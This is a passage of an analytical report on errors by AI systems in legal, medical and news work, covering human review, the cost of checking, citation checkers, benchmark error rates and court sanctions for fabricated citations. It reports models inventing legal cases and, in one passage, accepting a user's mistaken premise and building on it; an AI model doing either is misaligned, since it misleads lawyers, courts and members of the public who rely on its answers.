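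Finally, people check less carefully when errors are rare. Someone who has found 300 citations in a row to be correct has little reason to expect a problem with the next. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, a 2026 study of legal AI in India, surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. Encountering fabrications may have taught them to check, or students who were already careful may have noticed more fabrications.

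Most experiments may overestimate how alert people are at work, because they include errors so often. The Pakistani trial planted errors in half of the recommendations, and Dratsch and colleagues planted them in 12 of 40. A doctor who sees a wrong suggestion once in several hundred patients may be much less watchful.

### What remains after checking

The error rate of the finished work is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. If a model gets 5% of its statements wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 1% of the statements in the finished work are wrong. If the firm then buys a model that gets only 1% wrong, but the reviewer gradually becomes less careful, some of the improvement is lost.

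| Model's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors left in 10,000 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 100 |
| 1% | 80% | 20 |
| 1% | 20% | 80 |
| 2% | 20% | 160 |

If the reviewer catches only 20% of the better model's errors, 0.8% of statements in the finished work are still wrong. That is only a fifth lower than the 1% with the old model, even though the new model makes a fifth as many mistakes. A smaller improvement in the model could make the finished work worse. If the new model had a 2% error rate and the reviewer still caught only 20% of its errors, 1.6% of statements in the finished work would be wrong.

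The fall from 80% to 20% is an assumption, and a real reviewer's attention might decline much less. The damage from inattention is also limited, because once a new model errs less often than the old one did after review, the work will be better even if nobody checks it. A very accurate model's error rate therefore matters more than the reviewer's diligence, which favors an error-rate threshold. But when a model is wrong one time in twenty, keeping errors out still depends mostly on the reviewer.

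A regulator could measure the model and reviewer together instead of guessing. Doctronic's pilot in Utah compares the system's decisions with a physician's, but this doesn't show how many bad prescription renewals a busy physician would approve. To find out, testers would have to slip some known bad renewals into the physician's queue and stop them before they reached a pharmacy.

### When is a check worth its cost?

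Reviewers may also skip a check because it doesn't seem worth the time. On average, a check pays for itself when

probability of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss if it gets through > cost of the check

Suppose a false citation would cost a lawyer $10,000 in fines, fees and lost business, and reading the case would take $10 worth of time and reveal a false citation 95% of the time. If 0.5% of the model's citations are false, each check saves an average of $47.50 (0.005 × 0.95 × $10,000), which is more than the $10 it costs. The average saving falls to $4.75 if only 0.05% are false, so checking is no longer worth the cost. Checking breaks even when about one citation in 950 is false.

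Stopping at that point is reasonable for the lawyer, but the calculation includes only the lawyer's own loss. If a missed error also costs the client, the opponent and the court a total of $20,000, a check at the 0.05% error rate is worth $14.25 to everyone combined but only $4.75 to the lawyer. The lawyer will therefore skip checks that other people would want made. A lawyer who considered only Oregon's standard fine of $500 for each false citation would check only if more than about 2% of citations were false.

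A court can make checking worthwhile by raising the lawyer's expected loss or lowering the cost of each check. At an error rate of 0.05% and $10 per check, the expected loss would have to exceed about $21,000 per false citation. A tool that cut the cost to $4 per check would have the same effect without higher penalties.

But lawyers usually don't know the probability of error. Williams points out that the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion lets them check a tool's output less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results." A lawyer who has used a tool to summarize short documents may feel entitled to trust it to draw an argument from a dozen long ones, although its error rate on that task could be much higher.

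Williams also describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. Williams blames the policy for not saying how much verification the tool and task required. That would explain the filing well if the lawyer had checked and missed something subtle. But if the material included invented cases, almost any check would have exposed them, so the lawyer more likely didn't think checking was worthwhile.

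### The verification-value paradox

If lawyers checked everything AI produced, they might lose the time it was supposed to save. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any gain in efficiency brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify," so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible.

The argument is that lawyers have to confirm every statement from a language model themselves. The model has no grasp of whether a statement is true, and lawyers can't see how the model reached it. They also have strict duties of honesty and must stand behind whatever they give a court, so they can't accept a statement just because it is probably right. Their checking has to be more thorough when the work is more important.

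Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that even a draft that is 60% good saves time because editing is faster than starting from a blank page. It also objects that Yuvaraj offers no measurements of how long verification takes and relies on outdated studies of error rates. It adds that, before AI existed, many litigators did not read all the cases they cited. If that is true, AI has exposed an old failure to verify, but this hardly shows that verification takes little time.

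A lawyer responding to the critique argued that invented cases create a new kind of work, because someone can search for a long time and still not be sure that a case doesn't exist. This is mainly a problem for people without a paid database, since free ones may lack some real cases.

An example shows where the paradox holds. Suppose a memo takes a lawyer six hours without AI: two to find the relevant cases, three to read them and one to write. With an AI draft, the lawyer still spends three hours reading the cases and perhaps one correcting the text, which saves two hours. But the draft may have missed an important case, and if the lawyer repeats the two-hour search to find out, the memo takes six hours again.

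The paradox is therefore convincing for open-ended research but much less so when the lawyer starts from a fixed set of documents. In an earlier task in the Minnesota trial, students summarized a legal rule from five supplied sources. Those who used AI produced work that was 50% to 70% better and finished sooner. They were not required to verify every sentence, so the trial doesn't measure how long the task takes with full checking. But someone checking a summary of five sources knows where to look. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where verification takes little work, from core legal work, where it takes a lot.

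Doctors face the same trade-off. *For the record* reports that clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Editing saves time only if writing the note would take longer than that. Lost time is also the main concern about AI-drafted replies to patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. At a New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts an AI prepared for them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The AI also drafted replies to the many messages that staff never answered, which gave them more text to review for no benefit.

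Newer models may also add to the work of checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The newer models cited more cases per document than the oldest model did, and the cases were less famous. Less famous cases may strengthen an argument, but a lawyer can't verify them from memory.

### Automatic citation checkers

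Software could make checking cheap enough to be worthwhile even when errors are rare. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems as checkers on 1,300 short passages. Most came from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of the brief passages. The rest were statements by language models about what a case had decided. The systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

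GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the items it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Both models are out of date, and current ones probably do better.

Most of the systems found over 80% of invented cases and mismatched case names. GPT-5 also caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresentations, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because the page numbers of many cases are available only in paid databases. An automatic checker that reads the opinion can therefore find many errors that a hurried lawyer would miss by checking only that the case exists. The systems also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

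False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong. Suppose a checker catches 63% of bad citations and wrongly flags 6% of good ones, which is roughly how Opus 4.8 performed if each flag concerned a separate citation. If ten of 1,000 citations were bad, it would flag about six of them, along with 59 good ones. A lawyer who investigated every flag would read 65 cases instead of 1,000 but miss four bad citations. After dozens of false alarms, the lawyer might also start to dismiss the flags.

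Many false alarms arose because real cases were missing from CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener search did not find. GPT-5 searched elsewhere and wrongly flagged a quarter of them, while Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two-thirds. Liu and colleagues recommend wider free access to court decisions, which would help self-represented litigants most. Canada already has such access, and one tribunal there remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII."

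LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports that Yuvaraj doubts automation solves the problem, because a second AI system has the same weaknesses as the first. The New South Wales practice note similarly doesn't let lawyers leave verification to another AI tool. A clean report from an AI checker therefore isn't proof that a document has no errors. But lawyers still have good reason to run the checker, because a lawyer who reads every case and also uses software should miss fewer errors than one who only reads.

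### Source links and second readers

A system can also link every statement to the passage that supports it. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests this should help, since people corrected more errors when correcting them took less effort. But the legal tools the public defender complained about already cited their sources, and the lawyer still had to open and read the case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that showing users a rationale doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase their trust in wrong advice. A link to the exact sentence is probably more useful than a link to a 40-page opinion, because the reader can compare two sentences in a few seconds.

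A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. If each catches 80% of errors independently, together they miss only 4%. In the study of discharge notes, every possible pair of the six physicians included at least one who removed the invented splint, though this was a single error. The editor in the journalism study found 15 major errors that the people making the videos had missed.

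However, two people often miss the same things, and if both see the same persuasive but wrong suggestion, the second may add little. In the mammogram study, radiologists of every level rated about 80% of images correctly when they were not given wrong advice. It would therefore make sense for one of the two checkers to reach a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, as with exam marking. This costs almost as much as doing the work without AI, so hospitals and law firms could reasonably keep it for decisions where a mistake would be hard to undo.

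## How often the models err, and against whom they should be compared

When a reviewer misses one error in five, the number that get through depends on how many the model makes. The best-known legal figure, an error rate of 17% to 33% for AI research tools, comes from tests that Magesh and colleagues ran in early 2024, several generations of models ago. Researchers have since run tests in law, medicine and news, but these tests measure different things, and only some also tested people.

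### Law

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, compared ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with a group of practicing lawyers. In July 2025, all of them answered 200 research questions about US law, which law firms had supplied with reference answers. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it.

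The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products averaged about 80% and the lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi. Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that one AI answer in five was wrong.

The lawyers may have been somewhat better than their average score. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI thinks their shorter answers lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer. They also beat the products on four of the ten types of question, and had an advantage where the work needed context, judgment or a comparison of several states' laws. But the products won by an average of 31 points on the questions where they did better, compared with only 9 points for the lawyers on theirs.

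Vendors chose whether to take part in the Vals evaluation and could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key companies stayed out and that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the industry's tools perform. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found that lawyers clearly beat models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 at legal research, partly because the models invented cases. Those models are much older than the ones in the Vals evaluation, and Indian case law may also be harder for them.

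Newer models do not always cite more accurately. The rate of false citations did not fall steadily across the eight ChatGPT generations that Liu and colleagues tested. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 produced false citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

The error rate also depends on what the model cites. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a human annotator checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the models' essays and found errors in 66.9% of mentions of precedents but only 14.8% of mentions of statutes. OpenAI's o3, an older model given no examples, got 34.7% of all its mentions wrong. The essays were about Japanese law, so an American lawyer can't expect the same rates. But a tool that is reliable on statutes may still be unreliable on cases.

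Demir tested what models do when the right authority is missing. The questions came from US court opinions in which a judge cites a case and briefly states its holding (what the case decided). The model had to pick the holding from a list of five. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these." The answer key came from the original opinions.

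| Model, tested by October 2026 | Correct on the original questions | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev is a "decision model," which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It made the fewest wrong picks of the ten models in the study but also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did almost equally well on the original questions, but Haiku was much more likely to cite something when it should have cited nothing. A test in which the right answer is always available would not reveal this difference.

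These results probably overstate the errors of the best systems. The chatbots in the study were mostly cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, and they could not search for the case. Demir also chose how often to remove the right answer, and nobody knows how often a lawyer's search fails to find a correct holding. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a particular decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. However, the share of questions sent to a person for review even though a correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

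### Medicine

NOHARM measures how often medical advice from AI could seriously hurt a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built it from 100 cases modeled on questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. An AI grader then compared each system's advice with these ratings. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

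A system fails a case if it makes a recommendation or an omission that all three physicians rated severely harmful. In the current version, with most tests run in May and June 2026, 20 language models and four search-based clinical tools failed between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor who did nothing would fail 37% of cases.

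The grader was strict about omissions and often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it. A doctor reading the advice might well have filled the gap. The rates also describe potential harm in cases hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so they are a poor guide to simpler questions, such as one about hay fever. They are also hard to compare with the project's earlier results. The trade site PPC Land reported that the best single model in the earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases, but one case can contain several errors.

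Researchers disagree about whether specialized clinical tools are safer than general chatbots. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates in NOHARM, and Doximity advertises that its tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. But The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that found general models better than clinical tools. The instructions given to the models may explain part of the conflict. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete advice, general models improved and the clinical tools got worse.

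**Models from late 2026.** Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, released on October 1, 2026, tests whether a model can identify patients who need urgent attention. Each model read summaries of the age, sex, symptoms and history of 900 synthetic patients, and could flag one dangerous condition. Answers were marked using fixed rules, not by a person or another model.

| Model | Serious cases missed | Routine cases wrongly escalated |
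|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (older) | 2.0% | 40.4% |

GPT-5.2 missed no more of the serious cases than the newer models did, but it raised many more false alarms. False alarms would still be the main problem in an ordinary clinic, where few patients are seriously ill. If 20 of 1,000 patients were, Claude Opus 5.5 would miss fewer than one of the 20 at these rates and would wrongly escalate about 270 of the other 980.

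Cortico builds clinical software. AI reviewers, including some of the ranked models, wrote the reference judgments used to check its rules. The company also set aside cases that the rules could not settle. In an audit, models' answers counted as unsafe under the reference judgments in 27.0% of those cases and 14.8% of the cases it kept, so the published rates understate failures on complicated patients. The rules replaced an earlier answer key that disagreed with the reference judgments on 37 of 142 cases. Some of the strongest models had lost points under that key for sensible answers.

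Results for consumer chatbots vary widely. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic." In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians preferred answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, to answers by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. OpenAI designed that comparison and chose the conversations. It also reports that the share of health responses with a suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the share itself, so the fall could have been from 7% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.2%.

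A model can do well or badly depending on which part of a doctor's job the test covers. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, reports on a study that gave 21 models the details of 29 published cases in stages. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the facts. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors need that list early to decide which tests to order.

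### News

The largest study of AI and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about current affairs, in 14 languages. The answers came from the versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity available in mid-2025. The study's error rate is the share of answers with errors.

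The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports a problem of any size in 81%. Neither figure is a rate of false statements. The most common significant problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included attributing wrong claims to broadcasters that never made them. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%.

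Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The full report by the EBU and BBC shows that the gap was mostly due to sourcing, which was a significant problem in 72% of Gemini's answers and fewer than 25% of each other assistant's. A company can probably fix bad sourcing faster than it can make a model understand a complicated story, so Gemini's figure in particular may be out of date.

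The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers and viewers. Still, they are well placed to notice when an assistant misstates their reporting. The study followed a smaller BBC one from February 2025 and found progress in some areas. The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round.

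### Why test scores may not carry over to use

In most tests, the model receives a clear question containing all the relevant facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, examined what happens when an ordinary person has to supply the facts. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

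Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in only about 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, and participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as the AI users', which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 47% if the AI users succeeded in a third of cases. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

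Information was therefore lost both in what participants told the models and in what they took from the replies. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts. The models' replies also contained several suggestions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at choosing among them. Two people who described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain received different advice from a model, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

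The three models in this experiment are now old, and OpenAI says its newer ones are better at asking for missing context. That should reduce the first loss, perhaps by a great deal. It is less clear whether people now recognize the right suggestion. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real participants would do. A developer therefore can't estimate the improvement from a better exam score and would have to repeat the experiment with people.

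Legal questions from the public have a similar weakness. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers describe their problems in everyday terms and often start from a popular misconception. A tenant might ask how to sue a landlord for "breaking the 30-day rule" when no such rule applies. According to the paper, the most likely and most worrying outcome is that the model accepts the mistaken premise and builds on it. The lawyers and law firms who wrote the Vals questions would rarely start from such a misconception.

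A model can also score well and still be inconsistent. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each NOHARM case, changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the patient's history. Every model did worse on the variants. A hospital concerned about the patients who get the worst advice should therefore ask for a system's worst score across such variants as well as its average.

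### Four possible comparisons

People who agree on a model's error rate can still disagree about whether it is acceptable, because they compare it with different things.

The strictest view is that a system should match the best available professional. Supporters can point out that a model, unlike a single doctor, repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. But few patients or clients get the best professional, and malpractice law generally requires only the care expected of a reasonably competent one.

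Comparing models with ordinary practitioners requires measuring human error, which is often higher than people assume. Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 5% of American adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. In a 2005 study of 14 American newspapers, the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked the sources for local news and feature stories to check them, and they found errors in 61% of the stories.

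We can't conclude from Maier's 61% and the EBU's 45% that chatbots are more accurate than reporters, because Maier's sources could object to small mistakes and matters of emphasis, whereas the 45% covers only significant problems. The EBU's figure for problems of any size, 81%, is more comparable to Maier's, but the two studies used different judges and standards. Singh's 5% counts patients over a year and NOHARM's rates count difficult cases, so they can't be compared either. The Vals study is more informative because the same graders marked lawyers' and machines' answers to the same questions.

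Equal averages could hide errors of very different severity. A client who gets an answer that is correct but lacks detail might need a second meeting, while one who gets a completely wrong answer might lose a case.

Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which 66% of American physicians reported using AI, so the usual alternative to a model is now a doctor who uses AI, not an unaided one. The largest test of clinicians using AI in real care took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them about possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the final decisions.

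*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no clear difference in how many patients later said they felt better, perhaps because most primary care patients recover anyway.

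Before the study, Penda's own quality team had reviewed 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe responses. An audit that small could easily miss an error that occurs once in 100 visits. The main study is much stronger evidence, but it tested a warning system for trained clinicians, so it does not show how well GPT-4o would have treated patients on its own. Bean and colleagues got poor results when they gave the same model to the public.

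The Penda result supports letting clinicians use AI, but it also raises the standard for a system that would replace them. If clinicians make fewer mistakes with AI than without it, a fully automatic service that only matches an unaided clinician would be worse for patients who could have had a clinician using AI.

For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no professional help at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The National Center for State Courts found in 2015 that at least one side had no lawyer in about three-quarters of the civil cases it studied. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that about 4.5 billion people lacked full access to essential health services in 2021.

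Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing had more potential for harm than every model they tested, so they think anyone worried about AI's mistakes in medicine should also count the harm of leaving things as they are. This is persuasive for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. But people without AI help seldom do nothing. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group had no doctor and no assigned chatbot, and still identified more conditions than the people using AI.

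Being better than no help is also too low a standard. In the MedSafe-Dx test, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15.0% of serious cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9%. A company could offer the weaker model to people without a doctor and truthfully say that it was better than nothing. If the service can afford a much safer model, it is fairer to compare the weaker model with that one.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

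NOHARM allows all four comparisons for roughly the same system. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each. For two cases they could not use AI, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resource. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model available under the study's instructions. The score rewarded good recommendations and penalized harmful or missing ones.

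| Compared with | What the study found | Verdict on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Their ratings were the answer key, and every model fell short of it | Not a substitute |
| Generalists without AI | They scored lower than leading models working alone | Probably better |
| Generalists with GPT-5.4 | They improved but still scored lower than leading models alone | Probably better than the pair as it worked in practice |
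| No care | Doing nothing had more potential for harm than any model | Much better |

The specialists' row is somewhat unfair to the model, because a single specialist would also sometimes disagree with the panel. The third row depends on how the doctors used GPT-5.4's suggestions. They left out many good ones, and plans that included all of them would have beaten both the doctors' own plans and the model's. A hospital would therefore have a good reason to keep doctors involved if it could train them to use the advice better, and a weaker one if it could not, at least for this task, in which nobody had to examine or talk to a patient.

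For a chatbot open to the public, the right comparison depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious error occurs in 5% of cases with a doctor, 10% with the chatbot and 37% with no help. The chatbot then reduces total errors unless more than about 84% of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor. If users' difficulties with the chatbot raise its error rate to 25%, that limit falls to about 38%. If the chatbot's error rate stays at 10% but only 12% of cases with no help lead to a serious error, which may be closer to the truth for everyday complaints, the limit is about 29%.

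None of the tests above measured that share. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, but many of them use it alongside a doctor, to prepare for an appointment or understand a laboratory result. A regulator deciding whether to allow such a service would learn more from asking a sample of users what they would have done without it than from another exam score.

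## Do penalties and bans change what people do?

Courts have penalized lawyers for fabricated citations since *Mata* in 2023, but recorded cases have multiplied. Damien Charlotin's database of such cases held about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. The judges in *Johnson v. Dunn* and *Whiting* concluded that modest fines had not deterred lawyers. They may be right, but the growing count is poor evidence of that, since it could have grown even if fines worked well.

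### What the count leaves out

Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many of these decisions end in a warning. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, but Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for unverifiable citations and Westlaw had put a similar flag on 797, according to UNC Law Library.

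The number of recorded cases depends on four things multiplied together:

filings × share written with AI × share of those containing a fabrication × share of those that a judge notices and writes about

Penalties are mainly meant to reduce the share of AI-written filings that contain a fabrication. If penalties halve that share but the number of AI-written filings triples, the number of filings with a fabrication still rises by 50%.

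The other three have probably all grown. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 federal civil cases per quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that household debt and weaker federal enforcement, rather than AI, may have driven people to court. Either way, more people are filing without a lawyer to check their citations.

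Courts and opponents also have more reason to look for fabrications. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers have learned to ask for their legal fees when they expose one. Larger penalties could therefore raise the number of recorded cases even while reducing the number of fabrications.

### How many filings are written with AI?

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran the detector Pangram on 200 federal civil complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged only one of the 800 filed before 2023. The table compares their results for later years with a count of American decisions involving lawyers, which the legal data company Vaquill (2026) made from Charlotin's database.

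| Year | Sampled complaints with AI-written text | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 2024 | 3.5% | 14 |
| 2025 | 10.5% | 207 |
| 2026 | 18.0% (early in the year) | 361 (to October 10) |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of complaints with AI-written text and the number of decisions involving lawyers both rose 3.5-fold. In 2025, the share of complaints tripled, but the number of decisions rose almost 15-fold. If the sample is representative, greater use of AI explains only part of that jump. Some of the rest may come from better record-keeping, since Charlotin started the database in April 2025 and had to go back to find earlier decisions. Newer users may also have checked less carefully. The figures don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

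Kalish and Georgetown Law both apply the 18% figure to self-represented litigants, but Shah and Levy's sample also includes complaints by lawyers. The sample probably contains too few complaints from self-represented litigants, because the archive depends on uploads by people such as lawyers and journalists. It includes only 200 complaints from 2026, so the true share could be from about 13% to 24%. Georgetown Law also objects that the study of Pangram's accuracy did not test legal documents. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that false alarms are rare but doesn't show how much AI writing it misses.

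Cohen-Sasson studied only self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a group of other statutory cases. He looked for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favor. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share with this style rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. This measure is indirect and may miss chatbot users who rewrite the text. State courts may see more AI use. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

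Lawyers are using AI more too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

None of these studies measures how many AI-written filings contain fabrications. To find out, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings, identify the AI-written ones and check every citation, then do the same after penalties changed. If 1% of AI-written briefs contained a fabrication and penalties cut that to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 AI-written briefs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Automatic citation checkers could make this affordable. Shah and Levy plan to look for fabricated citations in future work.

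### Who gets caught

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. The lawyers came from 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices and 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%.

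Only 34 of the cases named an AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them and Westlaw's tools in six, so a rule against consumer chatbots would have missed some of the errors. Pfefferkorn did not record each case's field of law, but Vaquill's larger count of 587 decisions includes 135 contract disputes, 76 injury and other tort cases, 68 civil rights cases and 61 employment cases.

Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally likely to err. Finding out whether small firms are more careless would require the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size.

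Still, Pfefferkorn's results suggest that fines have limits. A fine can persuade a lawyer who knows the risk and has time to check, but she found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong, and a solo practitioner may have no colleague to read a draft. The typical fine isn't ruinous either. Only 158 of the 587 decisions record a payment of more than $1, and the median of those payments is $3,000, although some lawyers were still waiting for a judge to decide on a penalty.

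Making detection more likely may work better than raising fines. A March 2026 paper, described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), found that service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If a lawyer has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $3,000, the expected cost is $300 per fabrication. Doubling either the chance or the fine doubles that cost, but a court that catches more fabrications at filing also saves the opponent from having to find them.

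Courts seldom fine self-represented litigants. Charlotin's database lists six decisions about them from April 30, 2026. Four ended in a warning, and two ordered the litigant to explain. Punishing one litigant may also do little to warn others. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in his sample before, compared with 70% of the other complaints. Someone bringing a first lawsuit has probably not followed the sanctions in other people's cases, so a warning on the court's filing page would reach them more reliably.

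### Have penalties reduced fabrications?

The number of recorded cases appears to have fallen during 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better AI tools. Courts had also imposed some much larger penalties by then, including the $110,000 total in *Couvrette*, so deterrence is another possible cause.

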